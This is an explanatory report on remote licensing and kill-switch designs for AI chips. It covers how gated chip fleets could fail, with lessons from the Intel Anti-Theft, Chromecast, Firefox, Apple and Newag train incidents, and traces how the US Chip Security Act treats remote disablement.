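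The guarantee processor confirms that enough parties have approved new rules by checking each signature on the update and counting only the signers on its list, once each. An update can change both the list and the number of signatures required, so the parties who can approve one update can also decide who approves later ones.

An owner might not install a firmware update that contains stricter rules. To prevent this, each licence could specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. An owner who refused the update would then have no working licence once the current one ran out. With three-month licences, they could put off the new rules for up to three months.

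These licences could reach an air-gapped site through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so no data could leave by the same route. Petrie's security blocks could not rely on such a link alone, because their nonces must leave the site before it can receive a licence.

Very little of this design exists as hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype that measures power use in detail, which can help monitor a chip but can't stop it. They describe a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version, and think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts proved easy to fit to existing systems. Secure enclosures are already on the market, and in 2025 IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Adapting them will be difficult because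 an AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to release it without creating an opening for an attacker.

### Intel's check-in timer

Petrie and Aarne compare the guarantee processor to the Intel Management Engine, a processor built into many Intel products. One of its functions was to protect against theft. Intel Anti-Theft Technology, an optional feature of business laptops in the early 2010s, included a dead man's switch much like the proposed AI chip licences.

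The company's IT department decided how often a laptop had to contact a central server. Intel called this contact a "rendezvous" and gave the example of a financial officer's laptop that had to check in every day. If a laptop missed a rendezvous, a timer on the machine triggered a lockdown without any outside message. A 2011 technology brief from Intel also lists missed server connections as a cause of lockdown. The consumer version was more lenient, with a default limit of 21 days offline that the user could change, according to McAfee's *Intel Anti-Theft Service Help*.

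Depending on the settings, a locked laptop would not load its operating system, even if the thief replaced the hard drive. It could also block or delete the keys to its encrypted data. The owner could unlock it with a passphrase chosen beforehand or a one-time code from the IT department.

Intel combined the timer with an "off" signal, which it called a poison pill. The server could send one to lock a stolen laptop quickly the next time it connected, and some models could receive one by text message. The timer was there to lock laptops that thieves kept offline.

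The timer could also lock a legitimate user's laptop if it had been asleep when the deadline passed. Intel therefore let IT departments add a short delay after the laptop woke, with a warning, so the user could save their work first.

Outside companies could run the service. Principled Technologies, a testing company, used software from Absolute Software to manage Anti-Theft on notebooks from three major manufacturers and on a healthcare tablet. Intel's product therefore shows that a check-in timer can work on ordinary commercial hardware from several makers. An AI chip licence would be harder to enforce, however, because laptop owners had chosen the lock and wanted it to work. The gate on an AI chip may have to resist attempts to defeat it by the chip's own owner, who could have thousands of chips and a laboratory to study them in.

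Anti-Theft could go wrong even when owners were willing to use it. The security company WinMagic describes one case in *Intel AT was enabled; Device has since been re-imaged*. A customer had reinstalled the software on a laptop without first turning Anti-Theft off. The new software wasn't set up to contact the server, but the timer was still running beneath it. When the time limit passed, the laptop began locking every 10 minutes, although nobody had stolen it.

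Intel discontinued its Anti-Theft service on 31 March 2015 and ended support that December. An Intel help page last reviewed in September 2023 still suggests McAfee or the laptop's manufacturer to users who see the message that Anti-Theft has disabled their computer. One user on Intel's forum, aalat1, asked for the passphrase to a Sony laptop that held important encrypted files, and wrote that McAfee no longer supported the service. Owners who still had their passphrase could unlock their laptops without anyone's help. Petrie's designs deliberately leave out any such override, because an owner could use it to avoid the licence.

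## Could an outage, a mistake or an attack disable a whole fleet of chips?

An outage, a mistake or an attack could disable a whole fleet if all its chips depend on the same certifier, certificate or firmware. Most such failures would be temporary. In what engineers call denial of service, the chips still work but sit idle until somebody restores whatever their gates require. Bricking is much worse because it leaves the chips permanently unusable. Whether a failure is temporary or permanent can depend on design choices made years earlier, such as whether designers put the certifier's public key in replaceable firmware or built it into the circuit.

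Accidents and attacks can have the same effects, but they require different preparations. A backup usually helps with accidents, because unrelated systems seldom fail on the same day. But an attacker can choose a bad moment and target the backup too. One security goal of Petrie's 2025 design is that nobody can exploit the gates to block legitimate users, although he treats how a certifier should decide as outside his paper's scope.

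### What could stop the chips

| Cause | Which chips stop | How they recover | Could the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | One site, or every chip if the certifier's own servers go down, as licences run out | New licences | No |
| Destroyed signing keys | Every chip that accepts only those keys, within one licence length | A new public key, if the chip can accept one | Yes |
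| Expired certificate | Every chip that relies on it, immediately or at the next check | A new certificate | Only if the chip cannot accept one |
| Faulty update | Every chip that has installed it | A corrected update | Yes, if the chip can no longer install updates |
| Flaw in the gate | Every chip of that design, once the right conditions arise | A firmware update, if the flaw is in firmware | Yes, if it is in the circuit |
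| False tamper alarm | One enclosure, or a whole site if the alarms have a shared cause | New keys, if the chip survives | Yes |
| Hacked or coerced certifier | Potentially every chip it serves | New keys, repaired servers or a political settlement | Depends on which keys the attacker holds |

A lost connection is the mildest of the three cases, because the chips stop only as their licences run out and start again when new ones arrive. The main remedies are longer licences and backup routes for delivering them.

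Destroying the signing keys would at first have the same effect as an outage. Every chip would keep running until its current licence ran out, then stop. A manufacturer that still had its own firmware-signing key could then send out a new public key, but only to chips that store the public key in firmware. Besides backups, Petrie recommends hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it without revealing it. Using a separate key for each batch of chips, his defence against theft, would also limit the damage if keys were destroyed, provided the certifier doesn't keep them all in one place.

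Expired certificates are the most avoidable cause of a fleet-wide failure. A device may rely on a chain of certificates, and if any of them expires, every device that checks it can fail at the same time, anywhere in the world. Petrie's main design avoids this for licences, because each block holds the certifier's public key directly and a bare key has no expiry date. Chips that use certificates for firmware or attestation would still be exposed. A replacement certificate has to arrive by a route that doesn't depend on the expired one.

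Security features could cause a faulty update to spread widely. If each licence requires a minimum firmware version, as Petrie and Aarne propose, and that version is faulty, owners would have to install it to keep their chips running. Rollback protection would then stop them from returning to the last version that worked. The certifier would have to issue a corrected version with a higher number, which owners could install only if the faulty firmware still accepted updates.

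Petrie and Aarne would require more approvals for an update to the whole system than for a change to a setting within an agreed range. The extra approvals protect against a rogue signatory, but they don't help find bugs, and collecting them could delay a fix for a faulty update. A simpler precaution would be to install each update on a small share of chips first and make it compulsory only after those chips had run without trouble for some weeks.

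A flaw in the gate could affect every chip of that design. Ordinary testing should catch many such flaws, but one triggered by a certain date or by a counter filling up might not appear for years. Mixing several types of security block increases the risk for honest operators, because the chip works only if every type does. If a chip had five types and each had an independent 1% chance of a flaw that blocks legitimate use, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 4.9%.

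A false tamper alarm would normally affect a single enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold anything from one chip to a full rack, which has 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 system. If the response to tampering is to destroy the chips, one false alarm in a rack-sized enclosure could destroy all 72.

A single cause that affects many chips would be worse. Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors for temperature, sudden temperature changes and unusual voltages, among other things. A cooling failure could heat every enclosure in a building at once, and an attacker might cause one deliberately. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But each additional sensor is another possible source of false alarms. Petrie's blocks could have detectors that reset the allowance when they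 sense electrical interference, and an unstable power supply might set off many of them at once. The chips would then need only new licences.

The safest remedy is to respond to suspected tampering without damaging the chips. If the purpose is only to verify how owners use their chips, Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows visible signs of tampering would be enough, and it probably wouldn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Chips could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors could visit any site where the signals stopped. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary visit, but it wouldn't destroy any chips.

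### A hacked or coerced certifier

The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key can sign. A licence can only add to a chip's allowance, so someone who stole a licence-signing key could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't stop anyone else's. Honest operators would lose service only if the certifier revoked the stolen key before they had licences signed with a new one.

Update keys are more dangerous, because whoever controls the firmware can make the gate block everything. An update can also change who approves later updates, so an attacker who stole enough of the keys could shut out the legitimate parties and become the only one able to approve a repair. The chips might then never run again, even though they were undamaged.

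Revocation keys create a similar risk. If chips accepted signed messages that cancel a licence before it expires, this would help against smugglers, but someone who stole the signing key could cancel every licence in use. Each chip would stop when the message reached it. An attacker who can only block new licences has to wait for the old ones to run out, which gives the certifier days to respond. Petrie's dead man's switch is safer in this respect because it has no cancellation message to forge.

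An attacker could also disable the certifier's servers without compromising its keys. This would have the same effect as an accidental outage, except that the attacker might disable the servers again as soon as they were restored. To keep chips running, the certifier would need a way to sign licences on equipment that the attacker can't reach.

A government could coerce a company or country without any hacking, by ordering a certifier to stop issuing licences to it. Every signature would be genuine and every gate would work as designed, so engineers would have nothing to repair. The operators could recover only if the government reversed the order or the chips accepted licences from somebody else. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, since many states would refuse to give another country so much leverage over them. Petrie and Aarne offer two partial remedies: spreading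 authority over several parties and guaranteeing a baseline level of use that nobody can revoke.

Someone could also build sabotage into the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might try to plant vulnerabilities that let them disable chips with a signal or a timer. A subtler version would slow AI development by introducing unpredictable errors. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Ansari notes that a backdoor added during design or manufacture would spread through an entire production run. Such a backdoor is the clearest way to disable a fleet without attacking the certifier.

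The proposed defence is to publish the designs and compare them with images of randomly chosen chips. If every chip in a run contains the backdoor, a careful enough examination of one chip could find it. If only 1% do, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including one with the backdoor.

### Restarting after a power cut

With Petrie's 2025 design, a power cut would wipe out every remaining allowance at a site, and each block would need a new licence. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each:

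100,000 × 1,000 = 10<sup>8</sup> licences

10<sup>8</sup> ÷ 10,000 signatures a second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

The signing speed is an assumption, and a faster certifier would take proportionally less time. The data is small enough for a courier to carry on a memory stick. The nonces take up 1.6 gigabytes, and the signatures would take up about 6.4 gigabytes at 64 bytes each.

The speed of recovery depends heavily on the order in which the certifier signs licences. If it finishes one chip before starting on the next, 10 chips a second start working again and the average chip waits 1.4 hours. If it signs the requests in random order, almost no chip will work until nearly all the licences are signed, because each chip needs all 1,000 of its own. With 99% signed, only about four of the 100,000 chips would work.

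The waiting time also varies with the design and the number of chips that lose power:

| What restarts | Licences needed | Time at 10,000 signatures a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips with one licence each | 10<sup>5</sup> | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each | 10<sup>8</sup> | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each | 10<sup>9</sup> | 28 hours |
| 1 million chips with 1,000 blocks each | 10<sup>9</sup> | 28 hours |

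The first row corresponds to Petrie's firmware design, in which chips with spare licences in memory may not need to contact the certifier. His later design uses thousands of separate locks, which make it hard to defeat but also slow to restart.

Everyday renewals are a heavy load too. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, would need:

10<sup>6</sup> × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

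A certifier with exactly this capacity could keep up with routine renewals, but if all the chips restarted together, it would need a full renewal interval, 12 hours, to license them again. Renewing weekly would cut the routine load to about 1,650 signatures a second, but a certifier with only that capacity would take a week to restart the fleet. A certifier should therefore base its capacity on the largest restart it wants to handle. Ten times as many signing machines would cut the 2.8 hours to 17 minutes, but each extra machine is another place where someone might steal or misuse the signing key.

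Smaller restarts are routine. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Most of these interruptions probably didn't cut the power to every chip, but any chip that lost power would need a fresh set of licences. With a live connection, the certifier could sign 1,000 licences for one chip in a tenth of a second. At an air-gapped site, staff would have to carry the nonces out and the licences back in, so a routine repair could leave a chip idle for hours.

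Restarts could also use up the permanent counters in some of Petrie's alternative blocks. Five years of daily licences would take about 1,825 of the 2,000 antifuses he suggests, leaving 175 for restarts, or 35 a year. A block that ran out could never safely accept another licence, so the chip would be permanently unusable even though no one had attacked it. Designers could add more antifuses at little cost, but they would have to plan for sites with unreliable power.

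The certifier can sign a spare licence for the same blocks before a power cut, because their nonces combine an identity number with the counter and the next one is therefore predictable. If every block on a chip were of this type, the operator could store spare licences on site and restart the chip without waiting for a new one. A smuggler who obtained the chip and its spare licences could also restart it.

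### Expired certificates in Chromecast and Firefox

No gated AI chip is in use, so the best evidence about fleet-wide failures comes from other devices. Google used a certificate to authenticate second-generation Chromecasts, which play video on a television, and Chromecast Audio devices. The certificate had been valid since March 2015, according to Cyber Security News (2025), and it expired on 9 March 2025. In an email quoted in PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025), Google said that all devices of both models had stopped working properly, but it didn't say how many there were.

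Google (2025) acknowledged the problem on its user forum on 10 March, said the next day that it had found the cause, and began sending out a fix on 13 March. It declared the disruption over on 17 March, eight days after the certificate expired. Devices had to be online to receive the fix.

Some users had to wait longer because they had tried to fix their Chromecasts with a factory reset. Google warned against this in its first notice, but one user complained that Google's troubleshooting guide still recommended it. The reset devices couldn't be set up again until Google had updated its phone app, and that update reached everyone only on 20 March. An operator might make a similar mistake with a gated chip by restarting the machine, which is often the first thing people try and could erase the chip's remaining allowance.

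Users also got around the problem by changing the date on the phone they used for setup. A secure gate would have to block this workaround to stop smugglers, so honest owners couldn't use it in an emergency either.

Data centres would have some advantages over Chromecast owners. They employ engineers who monitor the equipment, and a manufacturer could contact a few hundred large customers directly. A ten-year certificate would also outlast a chip's usefulness for the most advanced AI work, though not necessarily its whole working life. But an air-gapped data centre couldn't download a fix, and an eight-day outage would cost data centres far more than it cost Chromecast owners.

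Mozilla repaired a similar failure in its Firefox browser much faster. Firefox accepts add-ons, such as ad blockers, only if Mozilla has signed them. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on a single certificate. The certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, and Firefox began to disable the add-ons. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, put the number of affected users in the millions. Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons.

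The failure didn't reach everyone at once, because Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user. Mozilla used this delay to send a temporary change that stopped Firefox from repeating the check. In effect, the change made the browser fail open for users whose add-ons still worked. Staggered renewals would give a chip certifier a similar chance to act before the whole fleet stopped.

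Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so Mozilla issued a new certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one, which made the existing signatures valid again. It began sending out the repair less than nine hours after learning of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Good security caused part of the delay, because Mozilla keeps its most important signing key offline in a hardware security module, and an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. Each incorrect attempt at the new certificate then added another hour or two. A chip certifier that protects its keys the same way should expect a similar delay in an emergency.

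Some damage was permanent. A number of users lost data belonging to their add-ons, and Mozilla couldn't find a repair that would prevent this.

Saint-Andre and Miller found that Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate and planned to deploy it, but the teams that signed add-ons believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. The teams that wrote the checking code knew that it ignored the dates for one type of certificate, but may not have realised that it enforced them for another. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan didn't cover how the browser would behave on future dates. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended setting the clocks forward on some test machines, which chipmakers could easily do before shipping a gate.

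Gated chips may be harder to repair than Firefox was. Firefox itself kept running, so Mozilla could send it the new certificate inside a special add-on. A gated chip would need a similar way to receive a fix while the gate was closed. Mozilla's first remedy was to switch off its own check remotely. On AI chips, this ability would let anyone who stole the right key unlock the whole fleet, but designers who leave it out for that reason lose the remedy.

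### Apple's unresponsive server

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released its Big Sur operating system, many Macs opened apps slowly or couldn't open them at all. Macs were checking with an Apple server whether the company had revoked the app developer's certificate. The Apple-focused blog Daring Fireball (2020) explained that the check was meant to let apps open if a Mac had no internet connection. But Apple apparently hadn't planned for a server that Macs could reach but that didn't respond. Macs that were offline should therefore have been less affected than those with a working connection.

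The problem lasted about an hour according to The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020), but a few hours according to AppleInsider's *Apple server issue caused app install, macOS update failures, runtime problems* (2020). Neither gives the number of Macs affected. AppleInsider adds that some people blamed the rush to install Big Sur. If they were right, the server failed because too many machines needed it at the same time, and a licence server might fail for the same reason after a large power cut.

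Apple didn't publish a detailed explanation. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) records that Apple stayed silent for four days, then promised "strong protections against server failure" within a year. A year later, Apple's public service status information still left out this server. If a chip certifier shared as little information during an outage, operators wouldn't know whether to wait or send a courier.

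The failure shows that a device needs both a rule for missing answers and a deadline after which it treats a slow answer as missing. Licences largely avoid the problem, because the chip checks them locally and can request a new one days before it needs it. A slow server would be much more disruptive if the chip had to ask for permission before every job or confirm its location each time it started. Apple also promised to let users opt out of the checks, but a certifier couldn't offer that choice because smugglers would opt out.

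### The Newag trains

The Newag trains in Poland took far longer to repair, and the people who repaired them believe Newag had disabled them on purpose. In spring 2022 an independent workshop called SPS finished servicing an Impuls train that Newag had built for the Lower Silesian Railways. The train's computer showed everything as ready, but the motors received no power. The same thing happened to other trains, and the railway had to cut its timetable when six were out of service. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who took weeks to start a train and months to find out why it had stopped.

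BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that the researchers analysed software from 29 trains and found that 24 had functions missing from the official instructions. One piece of code locked a train after it had spent at least 10 days at certain workshops, most of which belonged to companies other than Newag. Other code reacted when a part was replaced or when the train had travelled a million kilometres. The researchers also found a sequence of button presses that undid a lock, but a software update removed it after news of the repair reached the press.

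Newag denies locking the trains intentionally, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*. It sued SPS and the researchers, and the case opened in August 2024. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that the company wants almost six million złoty in compensation but accepts that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. Krechetov and Savenkova report that Poland's antitrust authorities and prosecutors have also taken up the matter.

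Some of the train locks, whoever wrote them, triggered at the wrong time. PC Gamer's report on a talk by the researchers says an early version locked any train that went more than 10 days without running at 60 kilometres an hour for at least three minutes. This also locked trains that were standing still for servicing, so the manufacturer extended the limit to 21 days and added the workshop locations to the lock's conditions.

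Another lock triggered a year late. It was apparently supposed to report a compressor failure from 21 November 2021, but the train was in a workshop that day and didn't return to service until January 2022. A correct date comparison would have locked the train as soon as it returned. Instead, the code separately checked whether the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The month check failed in January, and all three conditions weren't met until 21 November 2022. A licence gate with the same error could pass every test in spring and then disable working chips in late November.

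Diagnosis took so long because nobody had told the workshop that the locks existed, and the trains' computers didn't show them. On one train, the computer reported a fault in a compressor that the mechanics thought was fine. Under a published licensing scheme, diagnosis should be faster if the chip clearly reports whether it stopped because of a missing licence, a suspected attack or a hardware fault. Otherwise an operator might spend weeks looking for a fault in a chip that only needs a new licence.

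The Lower Silesian Railways had 11 Impuls trains, and a certifier could stop far more AI chips than that in a few days. Each train also locked itself when it met the conditions in its own computer. The trains didn't all depend on one server, so no single outage could have stopped them together.

Recovery would probably be harder as well. Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' computers, found the locks and built a tool to remove them, which eventually got every affected train running again. Secure boot would prevent an AI chip from running firmware that outsiders had altered, and no software tool could remove a lock built into the circuit. The chip's owner would need help from the manufacturer or the certifier, and one of them might have locked the chip.

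## Would the US chip security proposals require remote disablement?

No version of the Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, would require chips to support remote disablement. The first version, from May 2025, would have let the Commerce Department impose such a requirement later. Newer versions include a clause about kill switches, but it limits only what the bill obliges the department to do, and probably doesn't stop the department from requiring them.

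### From a boot lock to a location check

In early May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track AI chips after their sale and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a product abroad, not a licence that a chip checks, so the chip would have needed some way to confirm that it had permission. This lock would have failed closed, but a lock that acts only at start-up doesn't affect a running chip until it restarts.

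The bill that followed did not include the boot lock. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025, and the Senate has a matching bill, S. 1705. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four House sponsors from each party, including Foster.

The original text of the bill, reproduced in the AI legislation database AGORA as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have made Commerce require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Neither requirement would have stopped a chip from working.

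The second stage could have introduced disablement. Commerce would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That could mean slowing a smuggled chip, limiting it to small jobs or stopping it. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, the department would have had to require it on exported chips within two more years. The Secretary could therefore have made disablement compulsory about three years after the bill passed, without another vote in Congress. The requirement would not have applied to chips already installed abroad unless somebody re-exported them or transferred them to a new user.

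### The kill-switch clause

Within two months, the drafters had added a clause on kill switches to a proposed replacement for the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025. Under the clause, nothing in the Act would direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. The clause can't have been a response to China's accusation against Nvidia, which came at the end of July.

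The July draft also extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year and listed some acceptable mechanisms, including inspections. Another clause clarified that the bill would not require Commerce to mandate location verification built into hardware.

Huizenga then prepared a version for the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. This discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, no longer mentioned workload checks or changes to illicitly acquired chips in its description of the study. But Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, and still had to require any enhancement it identified.

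The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also recommended exploring location verification to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. This is a much more modest goal than controlling whether a chip runs. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, later argued that the Chip Security Act would put the recommendation into practice, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

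### What the committee approved

The 2026 defence act did not include the proposal, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill itself on 26 March 2026. Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* reports that the committee approved it by 42 votes to none, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of this version. Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism for every exported chip that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it. In June 2026 Huizenga revised the text as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which defines four acceptable kinds of mechanism:

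- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls them or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- pings between the chip and a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that Commerce decides can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

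Only the pings, among the three named options, require the chip to do anything. If Commerce accepted audits, a manufacturer could comply without changing its chips.

The committee's version also changed what happens when a check gets no reply. Under the original bill, an exporter had to report only credible information that something was wrong. Under the new version, Commerce must require a report to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A missing reply can therefore trigger a report even without evidence of smuggling, but the chip keeps running. The rule must also allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

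This is a form of failing open, since a missed check leads to a report rather than a shutdown. Suppose a million exported chips had to answer a ping every month, and one in a thousand failed to reply for an innocent reason. BIS would receive up to 1,000 unnecessary reports a month, though allowing time for repairs should prevent many of them. A gate that failed closed without a grace period would stop 1,000 working chips a month. But a report alone won't stop a smuggler whom investigators can't find.

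The June amendment is more flexible than the committee's version. Commerce "may" include the reporting duty but would not have to, and it could vary the mechanisms by region and company. For example, it could accept attestations from an American cloud company in Germany but demand pings from a reseller elsewhere. Chips in the United States would be exempt.

| Version | First mechanisms due | Reporting duty | Later enhancements | Position on disablement |
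|---|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | 180 days | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require any that it judges appropriate | Study includes modifying illicitly acquired chips |
| Draft amendment, August 2025 | One year | Credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require any that it identifies | Bill does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch |
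| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require them | Supporters describe a rule protecting chip functionality |
| Amendment, June 2026 | One year | Optional for Commerce | Commerce may require them | Bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the June timetable would require Commerce to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The first requirements would be due by the end of 2027. A study of enhancements could take until the end of 2028, and Commerce could then wait until the end of 2030 to require any of them.

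The first requirements must also use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That condition would probably exclude the proposed hardware off-switches from the first stage even without the kill-switch clause, because none has a working prototype. Commerce could consider them only as later enhancements.

### Does the clause forbid a kill switch?

Supporters present the clause as a guarantee. FDD Action, a group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, circulated a summary of the bill before the committee voted. According to the summary, *Action Alert* (2026), the bill has a rule of construction (an instruction to courts and officials on how to interpret a law) that ensures required mechanisms "do not affect the functionality of advanced chips".

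The June amendment would not ban Commerce from requiring kill switches. Under its wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip. To direct means to order, so an official couldn't claim that the law left no choice but to require kill switches, and nobody could successfully sue Commerce for failing to require them. A ban would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require". The two 2025 drafts used "directing" and "requiring", which do not create a ban either.

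The clause covers anything that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, which would include a dead man's switch or a degraded mode even if nobody called it a kill switch.

The clause also applies to the whole section, including the part on later enhancements, but it may have little effect there. The August 2025 draft would have made Commerce require any enhancement it identified, and the clause would have excluded kill switches from that duty. Since March 2026 the enhancements have been optional. This reduces the pressure on Commerce to adopt a kill switch, but it also weakens the clause, because there is no longer a duty for it to limit. Read literally, the text would let a future secretary decide that a kill switch was an appropriate enhancement and require one.

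A secretary who tried to require a kill switch would face serious legal objections. The enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms that verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and a kill switch doesn't verify anything. A court might also treat the mention of kill switches as evidence that Congress didn't want them. But one stated purpose of the enhancements is to improve compliance with export law, and a kill switch could plausibly do that. The study must also examine ways to prevent unauthorised use as well as detect it.

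Congress could remove most of the doubt by changing "direct" to "permit". Even then, another item in the same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. The department already attaches conditions to export licences, so it might try to make a disabling mechanism a condition of a particular sale. The Chip Security Act would not settle whether existing law allows that.

### The case for the bill

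The strongest argument for the bill is that smuggling continues despite the existing rules. The week before the committee vote, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. In a separate case announced on 25 March, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 a chip, closer to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 may have been servers.

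The dummy servers are a good argument for pings, because an empty case can't sign a reply with a real chip's private key. They are a weaker argument for the bill as a whole, because it would also let Commerce rely on audits, and an inspector who only counted boxes or read labels might be fooled. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which might give a smuggler time to prepare. Commerce could fix this with stricter rules, since the bill doesn't prevent surprise visits.

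Supporters also argue that better checks would make it safer to export more chips. The original bill described "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries as an expected result, and the June amendment would require Commerce to recommend ways to relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The prospect of looser rules gives honest buyers a reason to accept the checks, but Commerce would not have to relax the rules.

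### The case against it

The main industry objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it. The bill also addresses the objection by allowing audits and company attestations, which are established methods, and by limiting the first requirements to techniques that are already feasible. But this doesn't show that pings would work reliably across a large fleet. If they didn't, Commerce would have to rely on methods that are easier to deceive.

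Another objection is that a new security mechanism could itself be a weakness. Software that answers location requests might contain a bug that lets an attacker into the machine. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

The bill partly addresses this. The study of enhancements must consider whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, and Commerce must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The 2025 drafts also made clear that the bill did not call for mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June amendment changed this wording to "meaningfully undermine", which could allow mechanisms that add a small risk.

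The severity of the security risk depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who forges a report-only system's replies can hide a smuggled chip or trigger a false investigation, but can't stop anyone's work. A flaw in the software could still give the attacker wider access to the machine. If the mechanism can stop the chip, as a boot lock can, an attacker might not need that access to stop work. The security objection is therefore much stronger against a boot lock than against the checks the bill names.

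Rehman objects that the bill is too slow and leaves too much to Commerce. The committee's version allows one year for the first mechanisms and about four years for the most ambitious ones, up from 180 days and about three years in the original. The record of chip locations is also optional, and Rehman would make it compulsory because it could later help verify an international AI treaty. A compulsory record would make smuggled chips easier to trace but would increase the harm from a leak.

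Commerce could waive the requirements, but under the June amendment the secretary would first have to conclude that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers could not deal adequately with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

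### The bill in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, but was probably close to passing as part of the 2027 defence bill. In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to that bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the House bill.

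In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the defence package. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed and that leaders could release the text within days.

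The best known of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is very likely another, since it was one of the three under discussion in November. Its final wording could still differ from the June amendment, and changing one or two words in the kill-switch clause could determine whether the bill forbids disablement or just doesn't require it.

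### The November 2026 remote-access rule

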